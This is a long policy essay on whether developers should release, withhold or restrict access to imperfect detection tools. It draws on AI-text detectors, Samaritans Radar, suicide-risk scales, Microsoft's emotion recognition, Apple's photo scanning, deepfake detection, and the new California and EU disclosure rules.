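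Liang and colleagues had published their data, so competitors could run the same test. Emi and Spero of Pangram Labs kept the 91 TOEFL essays out of their training data and used them as a benchmark. They measured a false positive rate of 7.7% for GPTZero's updated model and 0% for Pangram. A company's comparison of itself with a rival deserves some caution, but this one shows that developers were now trying to do well on the outside test.

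Emi and Spero mainly credit their dataset and training method for Pangram's accuracy. They first train a classifier on human texts and on AI-written "mirrors" that closely match their content. They then run the classifier over a large pool of human writing and collect the texts it wrongly flags as AI-written. They have AI models write a mirror of each one and retrain the classifier with these difficult pairs included. Adding more randomly chosen examples had stopped improving the classifier's accuracy, because most of them were already easy for it.

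Developers also had a commercial reason to do this work. Emi and Spero describe high false positive rates as a key barrier to adopting detectors, especially for enforcing academic integrity. A university is unlikely to buy a detector if it expects hundreds of false accusations.

These explanations are compatible. Public testing exposed a fault, the prospect of sales gave companies a reason to correct it, and better training data gave at least one of them a way. Nobody knows how soon the companies would have corrected it without the 2023 study. Abandoning perplexity cannot be the whole explanation, because GPTZero showed no gap between international and domestic applicants in the admissions essays even though, according to Epoch AI, it still relies on perplexity.

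Publishing a detector's weights does not by itself improve the detector. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector still have the old faults, while Pangram became accurate as a proprietary product. These cases support outside testing more than the broader claim that a released tool will get better.

### Whether chosen testers would be enough

A developer might get the same benefit by giving access to selected researchers. Liang and colleagues could have run their tests with a modest number of queries to each detector. Some recent studies have relied on such access. GPTZero gave it free to the researchers who studied admissions essays, and Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for the use of its service. Karr and colleagues still concluded that detector scores should not be standalone evidence of misconduct, so testers can publish unwelcome results about a company that has helped them.

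Letting developers select testers creates other problems. If a developer turns away a critical researcher, the public may never hear of it. A researcher comparing seven competing tools would need permission for each one. The developer must also choose its testers before anyone knows which questions will matter. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* examines a concern about autistic writers for which earlier evidence was anecdotal. A developer choosing testers in 2023 could easily have left out anyone interested in that question.

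These points support a service that anyone can query, perhaps for a fee, more clearly than they support publishing weights. Epoch AI tested all three commercial detectors through the developers' services, which the developers could have closed if serious problems had appeared.

Published weights also let researchers check confidential documents on their own computers, as Park and colleagues could with manuscripts from an editing company's customers. Researchers can repeat a test years later on exactly the same software, whereas a company can change a hosted detector without notice.

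### Binoculars

The Binoculars detector shows what openness can achieve and how easily people can overlook a warning. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, designed it to avoid a weakness of detection based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain improbable combinations of words. A detector that treats high perplexity as a sign of human authorship will then wrongly attribute the answer to a person.

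Binoculars uses two similar language models to correct for this:

score = log-perplexity of the text / log-cross-perplexity of the two models

The numerator measures how improbable the text's actual words are according to the first model. The denominator measures how improbable the second model's predicted words are, on average, according to the first. An odd subject tends to raise both numbers, so it has less effect on the ratio. Human writers usually depart from the first model's predictions more than the second model does, which gives their texts a higher score. Binoculars labels a text as AI-written when the score falls below about 0.9.

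Hans and colleagues reported that their detector, Binoculars, caught more than 90% of AI-generated samples at a false positive rate of 0.01%. They released the code "for academic purposes only" and strongly cautioned against using any detector without human supervision. They also wrote in the paper that detectors are not worth using in every situation just because they exist. Business Insider's headline nonetheless described Binoculars as a tool that "may have solved the problem of false positives for student writing".

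Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, then tested the published code on 990,000 human texts and 340,000 AI texts. Binoculars caught 43% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the human ones, 70 times the rate in the original paper. If AI had written a tenth of a university's essays, about one flag in eight would be wrong at Mozilla's rates, compared with about one in a thousand at the published rates.

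The lead developer, Abhimanyu Hans, suggested that the collection contained many texts from older AI models, texts of unsuitable length and perhaps some in other languages. Mozilla noted that older AI models could not explain why human writing was flagged, and that a casual check found only English. When Mozilla cut the texts to the recommended length, the false positive rate fell to 0.4%, still 40 times the published figure. However, Park and colleagues recorded a rate of 0.0% for Binoculars on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. They used one fixed threshold for all 13 detectors, so the rate might be different at the developers' own threshold.

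Mozilla chose Binoculars partly because its open release made a test possible, and noted that many other systems are closed. This is good evidence for release. If the researchers had published only the paper, journalists could still have repeated the 0.01% figure, but nobody could have checked it so directly. However, the correction came after the enthusiastic coverage, and people who saw the headline may never have seen the new figures. Publishing the code also meant that a school could install the detector and ignore the notice, though Mozilla does not describe any school that did.

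### Displacing worse tools

A developer may also release a weak tool because the alternatives are worse, which was part of OpenAI's reasoning in 2023. A free tool with published error rates could draw users away from products that promised too much, or at least push competitors to publish theirs.

None of the studies described here measured whether people switched. A lecturer who read OpenAI's warnings might have stopped using detectors altogether, but a less careful one might have added OpenAI's tool to the detectors they already used and treated a flag from any of them as grounds for suspicion, which would increase false accusations. A free detector from a famous company could also attract people who had not used one before.

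The argument has become weaker for text as the alternatives have improved. In the Chicago tests, the free detector was by far the worst of the four, and Jabarian and Imas warn institutions against relying on free tools. They estimate that Pangram costs about 2.3 cents for each AI passage it correctly flags. A developer that released a weak free detector today would mostly be competing with better, cheap products. The argument is stronger for material that no good tool can yet check.

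### Journalists and small organisations

Withholding a detector affects local newspapers and human rights groups more than large technology platforms, which can build their own. Smaller organisations usually cannot. Partnership on AI points out that they have the local knowledge to judge why someone manipulated a video and what effect it might have. Participants in its workshops reported that platforms avoid sharing detection methods widely for fear that forgers will learn to beat them. Partnership on AI acknowledges this danger but warns that a completely private detector does not serve the people who check media for the public.

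Access to text detectors has allowed outsiders to investigate powerful institutions. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used Pangram to audit newspapers. The study also ran GPTZero on 1,000 of the articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written, and the two detectors agreed on 88.2%. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram had labelled the article AI-written and GPTZero had labelled it human. With access to only one detector, the researchers could not have seen how much their results depended on the choice of detector.

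The most serious objection is that forgers get the same access. One expert at the workshops estimated that someone with unlimited use of a detector could build a generator to fool it in a day. Journalists would then have a tool that failed on the fakes they most needed to catch. Partnership on AI therefore favours giving trusted organisations early access. That would serve vetted journalists, but small, little-known newsrooms might still be left out.

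### What published error rates teach

People can also learn the limits of detection from published error rates. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector after calculating that its stated false positive rate of about 1% implied about 750 false flags among the 75,000 papers the university had checked in a year. Do (2026) uses this example in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* to show how a rate that sounds trivial can affect hundreds of students.

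However, a developer can publish such rates without releasing the tool, and people may keep repeating them after the tools have changed. In August 2026, Do, the founder of an education technology company, was still opening with the 61% figure and described international students as the group that detectors misread most. The admissions study and the Czech tests are evidence against that claim, at least for the detectors they covered.

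Do also argues that no single accuracy figure applies to every detector. Any university that uses a detector should publish the false positive rate it assumes and compare that rate with its own number of submissions and share of international students. That rate would need regular updating. Jabarian and Imas expect detectors, language models and humanizers to keep changing in response to one another, and call for routine audits with public results, similar to bank stress tests. Auditors would need dependable access to the detectors, but a developer could provide that without opening the tool to everyone.

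## The case for withholding: false assurance and harm to third parties

With regular audits, a university would know how often a detector errs, but students would still have no say in whether the university uses one. Critics of public release start from this lack of choice. A lecturer who runs a free detector has chosen it and can read the developer's warning. If the lecturer ignores the warning, the person harmed is a student who did not choose the detector and may never see the warning.

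Critics also expect people to trust a weak tool more than its error rates justify. A respected developer's name makes the result seem more authoritative, and someone who gets a clean result may stop looking for problems. Once an institution has built a procedure around the tool, dropping it means finding another way to make decisions and perhaps admitting past mistakes.

On this view, release can also do more for a company's reputation than for anyone's safety. In its 2024 case study on image detection, OpenAI said one of its goals was to match or exceed other companies' commitments, which would further its position as a leader in "ethical deployment". It also wanted to reduce harm, and the two aims can coexist. But a company gets credit for a safety tool when it announces the tool, often before outsiders know how well it works. OpenAI also worried about over-confidence among policymakers.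 Legislators who believe detection works may neglect other protections, so false assurance can affect people who never run the tool.

### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014 Samaritans, a British charity that supports people in distress, launched Samaritans Radar, a free web app that scanned the public posts of everyone a subscriber followed on Twitter. If a post contained a listed phrase, such as "I hate myself", the app emailed the subscriber a link to it and advice on offering support. It did not notify the person who wrote the post. Samaritans wanted to give people a second chance to see a worrying tweet from a friend.

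In its launch announcement, Samaritans (2014) cited a study that found an association between rates of at-risk tweets and suicide rates. Such an association may help researchers follow suicide risk across a population, but it does not show that the person who wrote a particular tweet is in distress. According to a letter from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, the charity had spent a year on the app, taken advice from academic linguists, and tested the app on many people, though most had some connection to the project and many wanted it to succeed. A blog on information law published the letter in full (Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO*, 2015).

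The app made errors at once. The Register's *Yes, Samaritans, the law does apply to you* (2014) reports that a journalist set off an alert by joking about not needing a gas oven. Press reports put the share of genuine alerts at 4%, a figure the ICO quoted without confirming. By 2 November about 3,000 people had activated the app, and it was tracking 1.64 million accounts, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014). On average, each subscriber had exposed about 550 other people to monitoring.

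Many of the objections would have applied even if every alert had been accurate. People with mental health problems used Twitter to talk to others who understood them, and some said they would now have to censor themselves. A stalker or bully could subscribe and learn when a target was most vulnerable. According to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*, people could opt out only by asking Samaritans to add their account to an exclusion list. The charity had designed that list for organisations and opened it to individuals only after the complaints began. It defended the app by saying that the tweets were public and subscribers could have seen them anyway.

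The ICO did not accept that an alert added nothing to a public tweet. It told Samaritans that an email from the charity "carries a lot of weight" and that readers would probably see the tweet differently after receiving one. The app's name thus gave alerts based on a list of keywords some of the authority of a trained listener's judgment.

Samaritans suspended the app after nine days, apologised, and closed it permanently in March 2015. The ICO concluded that the app had risked causing distress and had probably broken data protection law. It had received no complaint indicating that anyone had suffered damage, so the case is not a measure of the harm, but it does show how quickly the affected people could identify dangers. The charity then ran a six-month public consultation on emotional support online. A much smaller consultation before the launch would probably have raised the same objections.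 Some advertising professionals told Digiday (2014) that the charity had treated the launch too much like an ordinary marketing campaign.

### Suicide-risk scales

Clinicians have also used questionnaires and scales to predict suicide, often by sorting patients into low, medium and high risk. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, advised staff not to use such tools or categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home (University of Manchester, *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*).

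Suicide risk tools are usually wrong when they flag a patient, mainly because suicide is rare even among patients at raised risk. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which urges training bodies to follow the guideline, puts the tools' positive predictive value below 5%. Even a seemingly good scale could perform this poorly. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients will die by suicide, and that a scale flags 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. It flags 80 patients who will die and 1,980 who will not, so only about 4% of its flags are right.

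The letter also describes the tools as "wrong over 95% of the time", which is true of their flags but not of all their ratings, since the scale in the example rates 8,000 of 10,000 patients correctly. Some flagged patients who survive may also have needed help, and treatment prompted by the flag may have prevented their deaths.

Critics of the scales worry just as much about patients with low scores. In the example, 7,940 patients score low and 20 of them die. Their risk is about a quarter of the average, so a low score is informative, but a hospital that sent them all home without further care would fail those 20. Actual ratings have done much worse. According to NB Medical's summary of later NHS England guidance, 80% of people who died by suicide while in contact with mental health services had been judged to be at low risk when clinicians last saw them.

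This "low-risk paradox" shows that a low rating is a poor reason to withhold care. It does not prove that low ratings cause deaths. If clinicians rate nearly all patients as low risk, most deaths will occur in that group even when the ratings are somewhat informative.

NICE told staff to ask what each person needs and how to keep that person safe, rather than recommending a better scale. This makes the assessment useful even if nobody can predict who will die. Clinicians cannot simply rely on their own predictions instead, because these are not much better. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict* summarises research in which most scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse.

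Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE's guideline draws conclusions too strong for the very little evidence included in its review. If they are right, NICE had better grounds for telling hospitals not to refuse care because of a low score than for rejecting prediction altogether. A new tool might still help staff decide whom to see first, provided that nobody lost care because of it.

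Institutions have been slow to give up the scales. The 2023 letter was an attempt to get professional bodies and teachers to pass on advice that NICE had published the year before, and NHS England later felt the need to call fixed risk categories "unacceptable". No developer could have stopped staff from using the scales, since they can keep filling in a questionnaire as long as they have a copy.

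### Microsoft's emotion recognition

A developer cannot measure a tool's errors if experts disagree about what a right answer would be. Microsoft had this problem with a feature of Azure Face, its face-analysis service, that inferred people's emotions from their expressions. Activists and academics had complained for years that software of this kind could be biased, unreliable or invasive and that companies should not sell it, reports Hill (2022), in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'*

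In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature, along with others that estimated attributes such as age and gender. One reason, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want AI recognizing your emotions anymore*, was that scientists had no agreed definition of "emotions". A test can show how often software agrees with people who label photographs as happy or angry, but not what the people in the photographs felt, so a higher score would not have answered the objection.

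*Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI*, by How, reports that new customers lost access immediately, while existing customers could use the feature until 30 June 2023. The delay gave companies time to rebuild products that depended on it, but also let them keep judging people for another year with software that Microsoft no longer thought fit for general sale. The software ran on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could have cut off access sooner if customers had not depended on it.

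Microsoft did not offer general customers a new way to read emotions. Fortune (2022) reports that the company kept the technology for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app that describes their surroundings to people with impaired sight. The people the app describes may not have agreed to it either, but its mistakes are less likely than those of a recruiter's software to keep someone from getting a job.

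Academics who study the technology thought the change was narrower than it looked. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the retirement applied only to Azure Face. Microsoft had promised only careful analysis of its other systems said to infer emotions.

### Apple's plan to scan photographs

Apple abandoned a plan to detect images of child abuse even though its expected error rates were very low. In August 2021 the company announced that it would check photographs users uploaded to iCloud, its storage service, against a database of known abuse images. Software on the user's device would compute a code for each photograph and compare it with the codes of the known images. The code was meant to stay the same when someone resized or cropped a picture. This method, called NeuralHash, could recognise only copies of images already in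 the database.

In its technical review of the plan, Apple (2021) reported three false matches among 100 million ordinary photographs, but cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photographs would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match. Apple therefore planned to act only when an account had about 30 matches, which it calculated would put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. Its servers could not decrypt the matches until an account reached that threshold. Staff would then review reduced copies of the pictures before closing the account and reporting it to a child-safety organisation.

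That calculation covers only accidental matches. It does not account for someone deliberately adding other pictures to the database, for example because a government wants to find people who share a political image. To guard against this, Apple planned to use only codes that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had submitted, and to let outside auditors check the database.

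These safeguards did not satisfy privacy groups. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, argued that the software would enable more surveillance and censorship around the world. Its supporters delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures to Apple's executives. Apple delayed the plan in September 2021, said in December 2022 that it had dropped it, and explained why only the following year, as TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) recounts.

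Apple (2023) gave its explanation in a reply to Heat Initiative, a child-safety group. It wrote that scanning stored photographs would create new openings for data thieves. It also feared that searching for one kind of content would lead to demands to search for others, and asked how users could be sure that nobody was using the tool for political or religious persecution. Apple may have stopped believing that it could keep its safeguards against such misuse in place under pressure from governments, though it did not say that they had failed.

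Apple added that scanning systems on other platforms had caught innocent people who had shared ordinary pictures of their babies. This is a weaker argument against Apple's own plan, because a new family photograph would not be in a database of known abuse images, and a single accidental match would not have triggered a report.

The main objection to Apple's plan, unlike the objection to OpenAI's text classifier, would apply even if the tool never made a mistake, because a government that wanted to find dissidents would prefer an accurate scanner. The case therefore supports withholding some powerful tools, but it is little help in deciding whether to release a weak one with a warning.

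Apple put more effort into Communication Safety, a feature that warns children when they receive or try to send nude images. It analyses the images on the child's device and sends nothing to Apple, so a false positive leads to a needless warning rather than a police inquiry. The feature may disrupt grooming, but it does not search iCloud for collections of abuse images, so it replaced only part of what Apple had proposed.

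### Responsibility for foreseen misuse

Developers can reply that they warned people and that anyone who ignored the warning is to blame. Samaritans took a comparable legal position when it said it was neither controller nor processor of the data, the two roles that carry duties under data protection law. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014) quotes the statement. The ICO disagreed because the charity had decided what the app was for and how it worked.

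Its decision was about personal data, but similar reasoning applies to the moral question. A university that punishes a student based on one flag alone has done wrong, but the developer may also have done wrong, since two parties can each be fully to blame for the same harm.

A developer is more responsible for misuse of its tool when misuse is likely to be common, when the harm is serious, and when a less risky form of release would have achieved much the same good. A knife maker knows that a few buyers will hurt someone, but it is not usually blamed, because nearly all buyers want to cook. OpenAI invited teachers, the people most likely to misuse its 2023 classifier, to try it. Nonprofit Quarterly (2014), commenting on Radar, advised innovators to ask beforehand who could object, on what grounds, and what harm might follow.

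A warning reduces the developer's responsibility only so far as the developer can reasonably expect it to work, which experiments can partly test. A developer that has watched users ignore one warning has less excuse for relying on another. A patient who reads the label on a medicine can decide whether to accept the risk, but when a lecturer uses a detector, the lecturer reads the warning and the student bears the risk, so the warning cannot replace the student's consent.

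Consent is still too strict a test for many safety tools. People who store abuse images will not agree to a search, and students who cheat will not agree to a detector. If everyone had to consent, even a perfect tool would be unacceptable. Critics can instead ask that people know when an institution uses a tool on them, see the result, and have a fair chance to dispute it. Radar failed this weaker test too. A developer that releases a tool to everyone cannot make its users meet these conditions.

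Consent matters more when a tool is supposed to help the person it monitors. Samaritans could have scanned only the tweets of people who had asked it to alert their friends. Such an app would have missed many people, but those who signed up would have accepted the risk of false alerts and the loss of privacy. Philippa Willitts, a writer whose account the app was monitoring, titled an article *I'm on #SamaritansRadar and I wished someone had asked first*.

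Critics also object to who bears a tool's harms. Most of the people who lost privacy or felt less safe because of Radar had not signed up for it. That objection applies even if 24 false alerts for each genuine one were acceptable overall, as they might be, since a false alert might waste a minute of a friend's time while a genuine one might save a life. Essay detectors are a harder case, because honest students may gain from less cheating but also risk a false accusation. This is much less fair if second-language writers bear most of the risk, as they did with the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested in 2023, than if all honest students share it roughly equally.

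### The costs of withholding

People without a tool still make judgments, and their judgments may be worse. A lecturer without a detector may accuse a student because an essay seems too fluent for someone from abroad. A fair assessment would compare the decisions people make with and without the tool, because a low predictive value alone is not enough to determine which are better. Nobody made this comparison for Radar, so nobody knows whether its alerts led friends to offer help they would not otherwise have offered.

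This reply is weak in the case of the suicide scales, because hospitals could usefully assess each patient's needs without a prediction. It is stronger where an institution must reach a verdict and has no better way to do so.

A demand for near-perfect tools may also leave the market to less careful sellers, which was part of OpenAI's reasoning in 2023. Microsoft's withdrawal did not end emotion recognition. A month earlier, campaigners had been urging the video-call company Zoom to stop developing its own version. Still, when a famous supplier withdraws, it removes an endorsement that may have reassured cautious customers. Which effect is larger depends on how many customers switch to another supplier and how many stop using the technology, and the reports on Microsoft's decision do not include those numbers.

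Apple's case shows most clearly whom withholding harms. Sarah Gardner, the head of Heat Initiative, asked Apple to revive its plan, arguing that survivors of abuse also have a right to privacy, which detecting the images would respect. In February 2026 the West Virginia Attorney General sued Apple for failing to detect such images. According to his office, Apple filed 267 reports of them in 2023, compared with 1.47 million from Google and more than 30.6 million from Meta. The gap probably overstates what Apple's plan would have found, because the companies run different services and one image can lead to many reports. But iCloud probably holds far more than 267 abuse images.

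West Virginia's attorney general uses the argument from foreseeable harm against Apple, which withheld the tool. Bloomberg Government's *West Virginia Sues Apple Over Child Sex Abuse Material* (2026) reports his allegation that Apple's design choices "recklessly and foreseeably" enabled crimes. Apple is more than a bystander because it supplies the storage. The state also alleges that NeuralHash, Apple's own software, was far inferior to PhotoDNA, which Microsoft says it gives free to qualified organisations, according to ABC7 News' *Apple allowed child sexual abuse materials on iCloud for years*. If so, Apple's reasons for dropping NeuralHash would have to count against PhotoDNA as well. Its fear of wider surveillance might, but any weakness specific to NeuralHash would not.

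Apple has had more success in federal court. On 14 July 2026 Judge Noël Wise dismissed a proposed class action by two people over abuse images on iCloud. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that she found that no existing law requires companies to search for such material, and said lawmakers would have to fix the problem. Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* reports that she also said the victims "deserve better" and called on both Apple and lawmakers to act.

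Douglas (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* that West Virginia's case will stay in the state's courts. The attorney general is seeking damages and an order requiring Apple to introduce effective detection. If the state wins, a court could override Apple's decision to withhold.

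## The case for limited access, and what the law now requires

A developer can release a tool to selected users instead of withholding it or opening it to everyone. Supporters of limited access argue that people who run a detector can learn how to evade it, and that people who misread its results can harm others. These two risks call for excluding different people, such as a forger who understands the error rates and a hurried lecturer who might misread a result but has no wish to fool the detector.

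Laws have begun to limit this choice. California and the European Union both expect companies that generate images, video or audio to give the public a free way to check whether content came from their systems. The EU rules also cover text, but let companies limit access to text checks to specialists.

### The detection dilemma

Leibowicz and colleagues gave the name "detection dilemma" to the problem that detectors become easier to evade as they become more accessible. They developed the idea with ten people from news organisations, technology companies and human rights groups. They ranked five levels of exposure by how much each reveals about the detector, from one that outsiders have never heard of to one with published weights.

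Open queries rank second only to published weights because they allow trial and error. Suppose a detector misses a share m of the altered versions of a fake, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of k versions gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

If the detector misses one version in a thousand, a forger needs about 1,000 attempts on average, the figure Leibowicz and colleagues give. A developer that allowed only 20 checks would cut the forger's chance of success to about 2%. But if the detector misses one version in ten, 20 checks give the forger a chance of about 88%. These numbers are rough because real attempts are not independent. Still, limiting access seems to protect a strong detector much more than a weak one, so a developer that knows its tool often errs has less to gain from restricting it.

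With text, evaders may not need access to the detector. OpenAI says that translation or heavy rewriting can defeat its watermark, and a student can do either without seeing the detector's results. The argument that public access helps evaders is therefore more persuasive for images and recordings than for essays.

Keeping an inaccurate detector secret does not make it accurate, either. The models in the Deepfake Detection Challenge lost accuracy on real users' videos, even though nobody had made those videos to fool a detector. The entry that had ranked first on the organisers' own videos fell to 905th.

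People who make fakes can learn about even a private detector from how its owner acts on the results. If a platform removes a video at once, the person who made it learns that the detector caught it. A delayed response reveals less, and a platform that only counts fakes reveals nothing about any particular video. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore suggest using the best detectors sparingly, on material that could affect millions of people, and sharing weaker versions more widely. A newsroom with a weaker detector could send an important video to someone with a better one.

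The paper also warns that if developers share too little, fewer researchers will work on detection and most of the people defending against fakes will miss the latest improvements. It recommends "goldilocks exposure", somewhere between the extremes, and concludes that no single approach is best.

### Choosing the users

Leibowicz and colleagues left open who gets access, what kind of access they get, and how they are chosen. Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021) took up these questions in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, after a workshop with roughly 50 organisations. They list six levels of access, including "detection on demand", which was not on the earlier scale. At this level, a person sends a suspicious item to an allied organisation that can run the detector. A local reporter can then get an answer without an account that someone could steal or software that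 takes weeks to learn.

Detection on demand depends on the allied organisation having enough staff, and a rumour just before an election may spread faster than they can respond. Stray and colleagues also want organisations that train users, run servers and vouch for applicants. Leibowicz and colleagues would encourage such organisations to admit as many people as possible, but would cut off any that vetted applicants carelessly.

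Someone still has to choose who controls access. A company knows its own detector best but may prefer friendly testers. A journalists' association would know which local reporters to trust, but it would need outside funding and might favour its own members. Stray and colleagues planned further workshops on the question.

### Journalists and rights groups outside rich countries

Limited access can leave out the people who most need help. Small newsrooms and rights groups rarely have detectors of their own, and Stray and colleagues add that marginalised groups are less likely to have forensic training or to know someone who does.

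WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, has offered detection on demand since March 2023. Its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force passes suspicious material from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* draws on more than 40 cases and reports that 36% of those the force analysed yielded no reliable result. According to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, the detectors were among the most advanced available, and the causes of failure included heavy compression and a lack of representative training data. About 72% of the cases came from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and nearly two thirds were audio recordings.

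The 36% failure rate is a rough figure. It represents around 15 failures in about 40 cases, so chance alone could move it by some 15 percentage points in either direction. Fact-checkers presumably sent in the items they could not settle themselves, so the rate for ordinary material is probably lower.

Experts were using the detectors when these failures happened, so giving more people the same detectors would not have prevented them. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), the full report on the force's work, gives the example of a walkie-talkie recording from the Sudanese civil war. The detectors could not reach a conclusion because radio conversations often use different frequencies from the recordings in their training data. In another Sudanese case, the software could not process the local language. These users lacked a detector trained on material like theirs.

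Developers need outsiders to show them such gaps, but the force did this without a public release. After it received noisy recordings from Sudan, India and Nigeria, some of the expert teams updated their models to cope with background sound.

In one case in Mexico, open access to weak detectors made matters worse for journalists. They ran an original photograph and a manipulated version through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one detector labelled the original as manipulated. The force's experts, using better tools, established which picture was fake.

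A detector can also fail people who need to prove that something is real. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a genuine video of his own speech as a deepfake. The force's experts confirmed the video was authentic but found it hard to show why, because failing to detect manipulation does not prove there was none.

anlen and Wojciak do not conclude that developers should keep detectors from the public. They want affordable tools that people can use without programming skills, and ideally without a stable internet connection. They accept that publishing exact training data or source code could help evaders, and recommend that developers disclose a tool's purpose, the media it can handle and its limits.

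### Making the generator's developer responsible

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release* that any organisation developing a generative model for public use should have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting the model's output before release. The organisation would then have to offer a public tool for checking whether the model had produced a given item, in whole or in part.

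A generator's developer has an advantage in detection because it can plant a watermark or keep a record of what the model produces, while everyone else has to infer an item's origin from the item itself. The proposal would also restrict the release of the generator rather than the detector. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and an unreliable detector two months later. Under this rule, it could not have released ChatGPT until it had a reliable detector.

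The effect of a reliability requirement depends on how regulators define "reliable". OpenAI's textGrain watermark usually became undetectable once a quarter of the words had changed. If regulators required reliable detection after that much editing, they would probably have to keep most chatbots off the market. But testing only unedited text would lead them to approve detectors that a student could defeat with a few hours of editing.

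The rule would also miss models that people download and alter, since a user who controls the software may be able to switch off the marking. Each company's tool would recognise only that company's output, so a negative result would not show whether another company's generator had made the content.

### California's public tools

California adopted part of this idea in its AI Transparency Act. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that, from 2 August 2026, companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must offer a free public detection tool and embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The act does not cover text. Companies that break the rules face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

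The tool only has to recognise its own company's output. It must accept uploaded files and web links, and other programs must be able to use it. OpenAI expanded its own verification tool two days before these duties began, so the law may have influenced the timing.

Companies must also collect users' comments on how well the tool works. The original wording of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2* required them to take relevant feedback into account in "any attempt" to improve the tool. It did not require them to try to improve it, and it set no maximum error rate.

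California amended the act within weeks. The amendment, SB 1000, became law on 30 September and took effect at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It removed the threshold of a million users, so the duties now apply to small developers too, though they may rely on a qualifying tool from another company.

SB 1000 also renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because a negative result means only that the tool found no disclosure. Someone who gets that result from an "AI detection tool" could easily conclude that a photograph is real. The new name may not change what people conclude, and companies may call their products something else.

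The amendment also changed the grounds for restricting access. Companies could previously set reasonable limits in response to demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of their generators. They may now do so to prevent people from misusing the tool for malicious purposes. That seems to cover a forger who repeatedly checks a fake, but not obviously an honest editor who misunderstands a result. A company in California therefore cannot easily close its image tool to the public on the grounds that people trust it too much.

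### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to make the output of their AI generators, including text, detectable. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June, is a voluntary guide to complying. Ninety-five organisations have signed its section for providers (European Commission, 2026). Companies that have not signed must still obey the act.

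The chair and vice-chairs of the group that drafted the code's detection rules said California's law had played "an instrumental role" in their work, according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). One of the vice-chairs, Dino Pedreschi, co-wrote the 2023 proposal to make reliable detection a condition of release.

Under the code by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), a company must generally offer the public a free way to check any output of its system that the public may see. The exception is for watermarks in free-form text, meaning text outside a file format that can carry metadata. Companies "may restrict access" to detectors for these watermarks to the extent that the detectors are less reliable and could mislead people.

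The code allows companies to reserve text detection for specialists but does not require it, so a company that trusted the public with its text detector could open it to everyone. A company that does restrict access must still admit verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, civil society groups, and educational and research organisations. The restriction is meant to end once more reliable methods have become the state of the art, but the code sets no date for this and no error rate that would trigger it.

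The code treats forensic detection separately from detection that relies on planted marks. Forensic tools, such as OpenAI's 2023 text classifier, look for signs of AI in the content itself when no mark is available. The drafters judged these methods not yet mature enough to meet the act's requirements. They made forensic detection optional and let companies limit its results to verified experts.

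| What someone wants to check | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in images, video and audio | Free public tool for the company's own output | Free tool, public wherever the public may see the output |
| Watermarks in free-form text | No duty | Free tool, which the company may limit to verified experts for now |
| Content whose marks are missing | No separate duty | Optional, and the company may limit the results to verified experts |

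The EU exception protects people from misleading results, which California's does not clearly do. To limit evasion, the code separately encourages companies to cap the number of checks and requires good security practice where uncontrolled access could weaken a watermark.

Companies that sign the code must measure their error rates on varied material, including content from other sources, and test how well detection works after editing and deliberate attacks. The code sets no maximum error rate and does not require companies to publish the figures. A regulator can ask for the documentation, but the code gives no such right to a student facing an accusation.

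Signatories also may not retire a detection tool unless they replace it with one that works at least as well and still recognises older content. A company that stops without a replacement must give the tool to the authorities. OpenAI could still withdraw a product like its 2023 classifier if it was only an optional extra.

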